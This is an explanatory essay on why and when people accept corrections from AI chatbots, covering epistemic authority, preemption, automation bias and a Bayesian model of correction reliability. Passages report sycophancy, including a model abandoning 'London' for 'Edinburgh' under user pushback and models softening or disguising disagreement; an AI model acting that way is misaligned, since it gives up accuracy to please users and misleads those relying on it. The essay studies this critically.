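# Accepting AI corrections: epistemic deference and the risk of surrendering judgement

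## What counts as accepting an AI correction

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude regularly tell users that something in their writing is wrong. Many users take the correction and carry on without objecting or checking it. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study this behaviour under names that include deference, compliance, reliance and automation bias, which do not all mean the same thing. Three invented cases help to distinguish them.

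A student asks a chatbot to check her history essay. It replies that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648, not 1658, and she changes the year. A man applying for a job in his second language deliberately uses an odd phrase because he likes its imagery. The chatbot marks the phrase as an error and suggests a stock expression, which he uses instead. A nurse asks the chatbot to check her calculation of a child's dose. It replies that her figure is ten times too high, and she draws up the smaller dose.

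All three accepted the correction at once, but it would be odd to judge them alike. The student probably did well, since she had no special knowledge of the date and a chatbot is very likely to get such a famous year right. The writer knew what he meant to say, information the chatbot lacked, but he deferred anyway. It is hard to judge the nurse without knowing whether she redid the sum. She could have done so in a minute, and a wrong dose in either direction might harm the child.

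### The basic terms

A correction is an AI statement that something the user has said, written or answered is wrong, usually with a replacement. The correction may itself be mistaken, as it was with the writer's phrase, or it may be hard to spot. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements in users' messages, finds that models often obscure their disagreement by mixing it with affirmation when they correct an error. They also object less when the user attributes the false statement to a textbook rather than a friend. If the student had written that her textbook gives 1658, she might have received a softer reply and missed the correction. A user who carries on after an unclear correction has not necessarily accepted it.

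Accepting an AI correction means adopting the AI's position, in belief or in action. People either accept or reject a corrected date, but they can move part of the way towards a suggested estimate or forecast. For *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) had more than 1,100 online workers answer questions on a sliding scale, see a suggestion, and answer again. The workers' answers suggested that people first decide whether to use a suggestion and then decide how far to move. The label on the suggestion, AI or human, affected whether people used it but made little difference to how far they moved.

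Pushback is a user's reply that doubts, disputes or rejects what the AI said, or insists on the user's own position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) sorts challenges by their target: the truth of the claim, the evidence for it, the AI's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to advise, and the harm that could follow. The student might reply that 1648 is false. The writer's best reply would be that a chatbot has no standing to rule on his intentions, and the nurse's would be that a tenfold cut could leave a child untreated. Alnasser and colleagues wrote their challenges as test prompts for 14 models, so their list shows what forms pushback can take but not how often real users choose each one.

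Epistemic deference is believing something because a source says so, rather than because one has assessed the reasons oneself. Everyone does this with doctors and timetables. Philosophers call a source that merits deference an epistemic authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition that ties authority to a particular person, subject and time. The source must be in a much better position than that person to reach the truth on that subject, and able and prepared to help, and the person must correctly believe this. Some philosophers would add that an authority needs beliefs of its own, which would probably rule out chatbots, but Lange thinks that reliability and a superior position matter more. On that view, a chatbot can be an authority for a student on the date of a treaty without being one for a writer on what he was trying to say.

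### Why a correction differs from advice

An AI answer is a correction if the user has already committed to a different answer. To accept it, the user must drop that earlier answer, along with any reasons for it, and admit a mistake. An AI answer that comes before the user has committed to one is advice. If the student had asked when the Peace of Westphalia took place, 1648 would have been advice, and she would have had nothing to give up.

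This should make people harder to sway, and several experiments suggest that it does. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, a supposed AI system assessed three cases and got the last one wrong. Half the participants saw the assessment before judging and half judged first. Across two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before judging. Agudo and colleagues also review an earlier experiment in which people picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a dish. It had a similar result, although committing to an answer first did not protect people completely.

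Order also matters for opinions. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had 278 people rate Amazon products in stages and found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed them more when they read the summary before the reviews. These ratings had no right or wrong answers, so the study is evidence about influence, not error.

People often give their own initial answer more weight than it deserves. In a standard design from the psychology of advice, the judge-advisor system, people give an estimate, see someone else's, and then revise their own. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move 30–35% of the way towards the other estimate, although going halfway would usually make them more accurate.

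These experiments mostly study implied corrections, in which participants see a different answer and have to notice the conflict themselves, whereas the nurse reads outright that she is wrong. It is not obvious whether a blunt correction would persuade people more or make them defensive.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose the nurse types "OK, thanks" and closes the window. She may have followed the working, seen that she misplaced a decimal point, and been convinced by the reasons. She may have skipped the working and believed the new figure because the chatbot produced it, which is deference. She may still think her own figure is correct but draw up the smaller dose because it looks safer if anyone asks. In that case she has complied, accepting the correction in action but not in belief. Or she may have dropped the subject and gone to ask the pharmacist, in which case she has accepted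 nothing. The transcript is the same in all four cases. The writer probably complied because he still prefers his phrase but does not want to argue about idiom in his second language.

Experiments can separate some of these. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In one of the four experiments, the last discussion was always about a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of participants to switch. Other participants saw only a single line stating the wrong answer, with no argument, and 17%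 of them switched, compared with the roughly 3% the researchers would have expected by chance.

A bare statement contains no reasons, so people who switched their answer after reading one had little to go on except the source, though a few may have reconsidered the question and talked themselves out of the right answer. Conversation had a larger effect, and the difference came from something in the exchange. Being convinced by reasons is different from deferring to a source, but it doesn't guarantee a better result, since the conclusion was false every time.

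What people type is a weak guide to which route they took. Jones and colleagues found that participants openly disagreed in 31% of conversations and asked probing questions in about half. Those figures understate how often people resist a real correction, because they include conversations in which the adviser took the participant's side. AI models can also sound as if they have conceded when they haven't. Alnasser and colleagues found that models apologised in a third of their replies to a challenge, but kept the original claim in 59% of those apologies. Similarly, a user who thanks the AI for a correction may not have accepted it.

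### Trust, reliance and sycophancy

Deference is a way of forming a belief. Trust is an attitude towards the source, such as thinking it competent or honest, and reliance is behaviour, such as using its answer. People often treat a measure of one as a measure of the others, but the results do not support that.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants an adviser that argued for the right answer in four conversations in a row, and others an adviser that argued for the wrong one each time. Participants did not learn the correct answers. Asked afterwards how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 3.0 for the accurate adviser and 4.0 for the inaccurate one, so they had noticed some difference. Yet in the fifth conversation, about a question on which they felt unsure, 90% adopted the accurate adviser's answer and 89% the inaccurate adviser's.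 *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites similar earlier evidence that features of a task can change how much people rely on advice without changing how much trust they report. The shoppers whom Wang and colleagues studied consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

People can also recognise that another judgement is more likely to be correct and still follow their own intuition, as in research cited by Logg and colleagues. By contrast, the nurse who draws up the smaller dose only to protect herself relies on the chatbot's figure without trusting it or deferring to it.

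Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It is a fault of the AI rather than the user, and it differs from acceptance, in which the user gives way to the AI. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user calls this completely false, and the model apologises and switches to Edinburgh. Sycophancy can also rule out acceptance, since a sycophantic chatbot might have praised the nurse's arithmetic and left her with no correction to accept or reject.

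### From automation bias to argument

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Skitka, in *Automation*, separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid missed it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one simulated flying task, students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives. Overall, they still responded correctly to about 89% of events, against 84% for students without the aid. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, confirmed that imperfect aids produce both kinds of error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, seemed to find the opposite tendency. They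 let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, and people who had watched the model make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when they had also watched it beat the human. Logg and colleagues then reported algorithm appreciation. Their participants, guessing a person's weight from a photograph, moved 45% of the way towards a suggested figure when they thought an algorithm had produced it, against 30% when they thought other people had. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see an algorithm err, and in their experiments people who had not seen the model perform tended to choose it.

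Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this came from comparing separate studies. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. This older evidence suggests that people would be reluctant to accept a correction from a machine that contradicts them.

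Those machines issued a number or a directive but could not defend it to a user who doubted it. A chatbot gives reasons and can answer each objection with a new one. When Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers in text chats, the model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. However, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade and allowed them to say false things, which is not how companies set up an ordinary assistant, and they had chosen questions that people often get wrong. The experiments show how persuasive argument can be, but not how often people accept corrections in daily life.

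Argument may also help users. In the experiment that compared conversations with one-line answers, Jones and colleagues looked at the early trials in which participants got no feedback and the adviser disagreed with them. In conversation, advisers persuaded participants 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. With one-line answers, true answers had no such advantage (25% for true, 32% for false). This analysis was exploratory, and the advisers arguing for true answers were also the ones with a clean record, so the result is suggestive at most. But it fits the common-sense idea that people who hear the argument for a claim have some chance of noticing if the argument is bad.

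Whether people accept AI corrections too readily therefore depends on three questions. The first is when accepting a correction is right, and whether the chatbot's word should replace the user's own reasons, a view philosophers call preemption, or be added to them. The second is how to measure acceptance in a way that distinguishes a user who is right to agree from one who would have agreed with anything. The third is how accepting repeated corrections affects a person's judgement. The nurse might stay able to catch a bad dose herself, or she might drift towards what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

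## Whether to replace your own reasons or weigh them

The student who wrote 1658 presumably had some reason for it, such as a half-remembered lecture. When the chatbot corrects her, she can drop that reason and believe 1648 because the chatbot said so. Or she can weigh her memory of the lecture against the chatbot's answer and conclude that the answer counts for more. Philosophers call the first approach preemption and the second the total evidence view. She writes 1648 either way. The choice matters more for the nurse, because if she drops her own calculation, she loses her best means of noticing that the correction is wrong.

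### From political authority to belief

Preemption began as an idea about law and government. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces the reasons a person would otherwise act on. A driver who obeys a law to keep left does not weigh it against a preference for driving on the right. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* sets out Raz's test for legitimacy, the normal justification thesis. An authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

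Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her summary in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) is that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. I may treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that a belief I take from them is more likely to be true, or to survive my own later reflection, than one I work out myself. Zagzebski argues that anyone who trusts their own mind has grounds to trust similar minds, and better grounds to trust superior ones, so deference can be an exercise of autonomy. She extends the argument to morality and religion, where deference is more controversial than it is about dates.

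Keren defends preemption by looking at how people criticise each other. If I tell you to take a doctor's word for something, I cannot then complain that you failed to weigh all the evidence yourself. Similarly, he argues, parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to fill the house with cameras. But he disagrees with Zagzebski about what an authority can do. A government can create a new reason to drive on the left, but an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons that it already has. If it has none, the listener gets a misleading reason. The student's grounds for believing 1648 are therefore only as good as whatever the chatbot's reply is based on, however confident it sounds.

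In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) points out a gap in the argument from trust. Keren describes what complete trust involves, but a person can trust partially while staying somewhat on guard, and often should.

### The argument from track records

The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski took from Raz, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than I am.
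2. If I let my own weaker reasons affect my answer, I will be right less often than the authority.
3. So I should set my reasons aside and believe what the authority believes.

Suppose a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 historical dates right and the student gets 70. If she always follows the chatbot, she gets 95. If she sometimes prefers her own memory on a hunch, she will mostly swap right dates for wrong ones.

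The first premise is about an average, but a correction is about a single case. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. The instructor was surely the better pilot, but nothing in the story suggests he had considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good.

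Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that an authority will generally have considered a layperson's reasons already, so adding them again would count them twice. They do allow a layperson to rely on a method at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and I see nothing in a clear sky, I may trust my eyes. In their view this is no exception to preemption, because the question has left the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, since it implies that the astronomer also loses authority if I look up and do see the comet. The reply also still requires laypeople to think about their own reasons. The writer whose phrase the chatbot marked as an error can say that his intentions lie outside its domain, but he has to think about his reasons to see that.

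The second premise holds only if people cannot tell which of their reasons are worth keeping. Imagine that the student overrules the chatbot on four of the 100 dates, each time because she has found a document that it probably lacked, and that she is right three times. She finishes with 97 correct, two more than the chatbot. A preemptionist can fairly answer that people are bad at picking such cases, since Logg and colleagues noted that people typically give too little weight to someone else's estimate. But people also give up good reasons too easily, as many of Jones and colleagues' participants did when they abandoned correct answers. A rule against weighing would protect people from the first mistake but expose them to the second.

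The two views also differ over how confident a person should be after accepting a correction. Suppose the nurse's calculation alone would make her 75% sure of her own dose, and the chatbot's reply alone would make her 90% sure of the smaller one. If one of the two doses must be right, neither starts out more likely, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, weighing them leaves her 75% sure of the smaller dose. With preemption she would be 90% sure. She accepts it either way, but weighing gives her a stronger reason to redo the sum before she draws up the dose.

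Weighing one's own reasons also matters when the authority agrees. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, points out that an authority's word plus a separate good reason supports a claim better than the authority's word alone. With the nurse's numbers, the chatbot's agreement would make her about 96% sure. But if the chatbot had merely repeated her working, its agreement would add little, and Constantin and Grundmann's worry about double counting would apply. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much the authority's evidence overlaps with one's own, which a chatbot's user often cannot tell.

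### Absurd claims, predatory experts and understanding

A person who has set all their own reasons aside seems unable to notice when an authority goes badly wrong. In Zagzebski's own example, a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Preemptionists reply that the patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann argues that laypeople can always do this with reasons from outside the subject: other authorities disagree, the claim contains a logical mistake, or it conflicts with what other disciplines have established.

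This reply is weaker than it first appears. Most patients would reject an instruction to take 4,000 pills without asking a second doctor or finding a contradiction, because they know a little about pills. That knowledge is the kind of reason about medicine that preemption requires them to set aside. A preemptionist could say that the absurdity is evidence about the doctor, which patients may keep. But the instruction counts against the doctor only because the patient still has some view about doses.

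Jäger reports a related objection from Jennifer Lackey. If terrorists or white supremacists have shaped someone's thinking, that person will choose authorities by the group's standards and may conscientiously judge that its leaders are more likely to be right. The person passes Zagzebski's test and then has no reasons left with which to correct the leaders' beliefs. Jäger replies that these leaders were never authorities on his preferred definition, which requires an authority to actually be in a better position to know.

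That answer helps less with another of Lackey's problems, the predatory expert, who has real expertise and abuses the trust it brings. A doctor might tell a patient that an assault is a treatment. The doctor knows more medicine than the patient, but her discomfort may be her best evidence that something is wrong. Jäger's fuller definition also requires an authority to be prepared to help, so it correctly excludes the doctor. But the patient can reach that verdict only if she still takes her discomfort into account.

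Even a correct and well-meaning authority can leave a person without an understanding of why a claim is true. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach and contrasts it with Socratic authority. A Socratic authority helps people see how the reasons for and against a claim fit together, and may not know the answer. He observes that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their reasons went wrong, not to replace all of them with the teacher's opinion. The student loses little by taking 1648 on authority, because there is little to understand about a date. If the chatbot had corrected her account of why the war ended, she could adopt the new conclusion and still be unable to explain it.

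In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), Grundmann argues that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking helps conspiracy theories spread and undermines trust in experts, and that people should typically defer without using any of their own reasons about the subject. His argument has some force against a layperson who rejects vaccines after an evening's reading, but it assumes that the layperson has already found the right experts.

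### How a layperson can recognise an authority

Even a strict preemptionist has to keep their reasons for thinking that the source is an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority. The standard treatment of the problem is Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which is about how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias or self-interest, and past track record.

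All five change when the source is an AI. Novices who cannot follow an argument can still notice which expert answers objections better, but a chatbot answers nearly everything fluently, even when it is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence. Goldman warned that a disciple who repeats whatever a guru says adds nothing to the guru's word, and two chatbots that learned from much the same text may share a mistake. On bias, Lange thinks AI systems have the advantage of working without social or economic pressure. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is more cautious, comparing human bias to gaps in a model's training data and mentioning the biases of the people who build it. The companies that sell chatbots also have commercial interests.

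Chatbots have test scores instead of credentials. A high score on a medical exam is evidence of reliability, but only for the version of the model that was tested and the kind of question on the exam, and the nurse may be using a different version on a messier problem. Track record is the most useful of the five because a layperson can sometimes check it directly, for example by seeing whether a predicted eclipse happens. A user who has looked up the last 20 dates that a chatbot corrected has some evidence of whether to trust the next one. Without such checks, people learn little about a chatbot's reliability from using it for a long time, which is why Jones and colleagues' participants followed good and bad advisers about equally.

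A licence also makes its holder answerable, because a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a similar problem for research, where scientists rely on relationships of trust that are widely thought possible only between accountable agents. Sparrow and Flenady's condition seems too strict for the student, who has good grounds for believing 1648 if the chatbot is reliable about famous dates, even if no one takes responsibility for the reply. It is more plausible for the nurse, because accountability gives a source an incentive to be careful and gives anyone harmed a way to seek redress. A hospital would want both before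 it let a chatbot overrule its staff.

### Lange's alternative to AI preemptionism

Lange asks what users should do if some AI systems qualify as authorities, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. One possible answer is AI preemptionism, the view that a recognised system's output on a claim within its domain replaces the user's own reasons for and against that claim. Lange grants that the track-record argument looks even better for machines than for people, because some narrow systems are more accurate than human experts, do not get tired, and improve faster than a person can.

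Lange nevertheless thinks that AI makes the old objections worse. An expert may not have considered everything a layperson knows, but users are especially likely to assume that a system that is usually right has already taken their reasons into account. Lackey's worry about corrupt communities also becomes more serious, because AI systems can shape what people see and read without their noticing. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their competence, whereas Lange thinks that AI systems lack these clear signs of failure. A person who preempts also gives up their own basis for a belief, and an opaque system may not provide another. For example, a doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with the system's may not know which features of the case it relied on.

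Some of this applies better to a program that returns only a diagnosis than to a chatbot, which can explain its answer, express doubt and reconsider when the user tells it something new. But a chatbot's explanation may not match the process that produced the answer, and a fluent explanation of a false claim can make the error harder to spot.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which an AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of four conditions, or defeaters, holds:

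- **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

None of these conditions holds for the student, so she should accept the correction. The writer has novel evidence, because the chatbot did not know that he chose the odd phrase for its imagery. If the nurse left the child's kidney disease out of her message, she too has evidence that the chatbot lacked. She could tell it about the disease and ask again, which Lange explicitly allows, or weigh the fact herself. If the pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot, the nurse has a conflicting authority.

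Lange claims three advantages for this view. It should slow the loss of human expertise, because experts have to stay alert to defeaters. It gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, since someone must be there to notice when a defeater holds. It also explains why distrust of an AI can be rational when nobody has shown that the system is reliable. The claim about expertise is a prediction about behaviour, and Lange offers no measurements to support it.

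In practice, Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers whenever no defeater holds. Lange does not say how much weight the user's own reasons should carry. Grundmann's advice on outrageous claims already allows a layperson to reject an authority because other authorities disagree. The difference is Lange's fourth defeater, which lets users resist because of what they know about the question itself. To apply it, they must keep their own reasons in mind, at least long enough to ask whether the AI has considered them. A complete novice may have no such reasons, and may not recognise the other defeaters either.

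Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to detect when a defeater holds. He thinks the nearest examples are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. AI models have become far more capable since he wrote, but greater accuracy satisfies only the first requirement. A general chatbot that corrects dates, idioms and doses has no single validated domain, so its users often cannot rely on Lange's default and have to treat its corrections as ordinary evidence whose strength varies by subject.

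### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Lange's question arises only if an AI can be an authority, which seems impossible if authorities must have beliefs, as is usually assumed. Rico Hauswald has done the most to show how an AI could be one. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald saw that he could deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, and he chose the last. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what one believes. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected to the truth.

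Bell objects that Hauswald's definition of an authority is too broad. Tree rings are a reliable sign of a tree's age, so they would count as authorities on it. Bell prefers not to redefine "authority" and instead reasons about an AI as if it were a human testifier, while watching for differences that matter to the question at hand. Applying Goldman's five kinds of evidence to chatbots is an example of this approach. The tree rings are a good objection to Hauswald's use of the word "authority", but they do little to show that reliable outputs are poor grounds for belief, since people are right to rely on tree rings to judge a tree's age.

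Mizrahi argues that language models do not deserve epistemic respect because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce and are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing claims without regard for whether they are true. Hauswald replied in the journal SERRC in January 2026, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is a good one, since a thermometer can be reliable without any regard for truth.

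Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that the outputs are not reliable in the right way. They describe a language model as a system that continues patterns in text, so that making it larger makes it more fluent but brings it no closer to the truth. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because models have since produced long proofs in which every step is valid. But their warning about users still holds, since a reader who receives a finished answer can feel they know something without having judged it.

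Others take positions in between. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI cannot be an expert because expertise requires understanding, but they grant it a weak kind of authority in some contexts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that being a scientific instrument need not rule out being an expert. Someone could accept Hauswald's account of authority and still reject preemption, as Lange does. For a user facing a correction, the source's reliability and who is accountable for its mistakes matter more than whether it qualifies as an expert or an authority.

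### A correction that no expert can assess

Both views are harder to defend when the user is the best expert available. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as healthy, but an AI system reports that it shows an early cancer. She looks again and sees no sign of it. Neither do two colleagues, and the system cannot point to any feature they recognise.

Most of Goldman's evidence is now missing or counts against the system, because there is no argument to follow and the other experts disagree with it. On Lange's view, their disagreement is a defeater only if they are comparably reliable. If every human disagreement counted as a defeater, an AI could never correct a mistake that all the humans shared, and those corrections are among the most valuable.

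When nobody can explain an AI system's reading of a scan, a radiologist can still judge it by the system's track record. If the system has flagged hundreds of scans that radiologists passed as healthy, and most of those patients turned out to have cancer, she has strong grounds to accept its reading. Her own impression that the scan looks clear deserves little weight, because it is based on the same image the system analysed. But if she knows that the patient once had surgery that left unusual scars, and the system had only the image, she has a reason of her own that the system's reading didn't account for. She can also order a biopsy, which would settle the matter without anyone having to defer.

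Deferring to an AI is harder to justify when it has no track record. An AI might correct a historian's guess about who wrote an anonymous medieval letter when no other scholar can judge the answer and no document will ever settle it. Even a preemptionist should hesitate, because the argument for preemption assumes that the source is right more often than the historian on questions of this kind, and nobody has been able to check whether this is true. Success on attributions that scholars can verify would be some evidence of reliability, though perhaps not on the hardest cases. The historian can reasonably become less sure of her guess without adopting the AI's.

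### A proof that a machine has checked

A theorem can also be impossible for any one person to check and still be far more secure than the letter. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran his own computer checks and confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

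If an AI finds a proof of a conjecture and the proof checker Lean verifies it, a mathematician who had always suspected that the conjecture was false has to accept that she was wrong. She is relying on Lean's check, not deferring to the AI. Once the proof has passed, the AI's assurance that it works adds almost nothing, because Lean would have accepted the same proof from a student or from a model that often makes things up.

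She does defer to the checker, since she has not assessed the lines herself and believes they are all valid because a program passed them. Freiman (2023) argues that beliefs people form on the say-so of a conversational AI fit neither of the usual categories, belief based on testimony and belief based on an instrument. Lean is an easier case because it doesn't try to persuade, it applies fixed rules, and anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check. Mathematicians can therefore trust it for reasons that don't depend on how much they trust the AI.

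Lean cannot check whether the formal statement at the head of the proof matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If a definition is wrong, Lean would correctly accept a proof of something else. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, and check that the proof uses no extra assumptions. The mathematician can do that herself or rely on colleagues who have. A member of the public who hears the news defers to all of these people, and probably to a journalist as well.

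Preemption suits the steps that Lean has passed. Her old suspicion gives her no good reason to doubt them, so she should set it aside when judging them. The total evidence view suits the definitions, because her suspicion is a reason to read them carefully before she changes her mind. If she also wants to know why the conjecture is true, Lean's result won't help her, and she will need an explanation of the proof, possibly from the AI.

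The nurse can split her problem in the same way. She can settle the arithmetic with a calculator and then set aside both her first answer and the chatbot's, but the calculator won't show whether she typed in the right weight for the child.

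## How often a user should accept corrections

Few users look up a date or redo a sum every time a chatbot corrects them. Most have to judge how far to believe the correction without checking it, and that depends on how often they make mistakes as well as how often the chatbot does.

### The chance that the user was wrong

Let w be the chance that the user's answer was wrong before the AI replied. Let h be the chance that the AI corrects an answer that really is wrong, and f the chance that it "corrects" one that is right. A correction can arise in two ways. The user was wrong and the AI caught it, which has probability hw, or the user was right and the AI objected anyway, which has probability f(1 − w). Given a correction, the chance that the user was wrong is therefore:

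P = hw / (hw + f(1 − w))

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose an AI corrects 60% of a user's wrong answers and 5% of her right ones. An ordinary user gets 30% of questions wrong, so out of 1,000 answers, the AI corrects 180 of her 300 wrong ones and 35 of her 700 right ones. Of those 215 corrections, 180, or 84%, are justified. For a beginner who is wrong half the time, 92% of corrections are justified. For an expert who is wrong 5% of the time, only 39% are, because she makes so few errors that the AI corrects more of her right answers than her wrong ones.

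| | Beginner | Ordinary user | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong beforehand (w) | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of being wrong, given a correction (P) | 92% | 84% | 39% |
| Chance of being wrong, given no correction | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Accuracy after rejecting every correction | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy after accepting every correction | 77.5% | 84.5% | 93.3% |

The last row assumes that the AI supplies the right answer whenever the user was wrong.

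An expert should doubt a correction that a beginner should accept. Engineers know a similar effect from alarms. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes how a skilled operator changes the number of events that should trigger a warning, which makes the warnings she gets less informative.

The calculation is easier in odds. A correction multiplies the odds that the user was wrong by h/f, which measures how strong the correction is as evidence. Here h/f is 12, so the beginner's odds of being wrong rise from 1:1 to 12:1, and the expert's from 1:19 to 12:19.

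### When to accept everything

If the ordinary user cannot tell good corrections from bad ones, her best policy is to accept all 215. She gains 180 right answers and loses 35. If she accepts only 84% of them, to match the share that are good, and picks the refusals at random, her accuracy drops from 84.5% to about 82%, because most of the corrections she refuses will be good.

A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a user is careless, since someone who accepts every correction may be doing as well as anyone in her position could. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a user should accept by default whenever w is above f/(h + f), which in this example is about 8%, or one answer in 13.

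The value of w depends more on the question than on the person. A historian may be an expert on the Peace of Westphalia but a beginner on her tax return. A writer who makes some mistakes can still have a low w for each sentence. If f is 5%, the AI will make one false correction on average to a page of 20 correct sentences. Fluent writers should therefore be slower to accept edits than the student was to accept a correction to a date she half remembered.

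### Reluctant and strict models

Many chatbots are reluctant to contradict users. This can make each correction stronger evidence that the user is wrong, because a reluctant chatbot may require more evidence before it corrects someone. Signal-detection theory calls the amount of evidence an observer requires before responding its criterion, and separates this from its sensitivity, which is how well it tells signal from noise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and gives the usual formula for sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve.

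If the AI in the example keeps its sensitivity of about 1.9 but adopts a stricter criterion, so that it corrects only 40% of real errors, its false-correction rate falls to about 1.6% and h/f rises from 12 to about 25. An expert it corrects is then 57% likely to be wrong. But when the AI says nothing, the chance that the ordinary user was wrong rises from 15% to 21%. A correction from a sycophantic chatbot can therefore be stronger evidence of a mistake than one from a blunt chatbot, though the sycophantic chatbot's approval is weaker evidence that the user is right.

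Real models do not always follow this pattern. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, put about 13,000 claims to several models, wording each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. As the wording grew more insistent, the share of false claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected fell from 84% to 59%. The share of true claims it failed to agree with fell proportionally more, from 20% to 9%, so its rejections became stronger evidence that a claim was false. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini showed no such gain, and rejections by the smaller GPT-OSS 20B became weaker evidence. A model's reluctance to correct users makes its corrections more reliable only if it reduces false corrections by a larger proportion than true ones.

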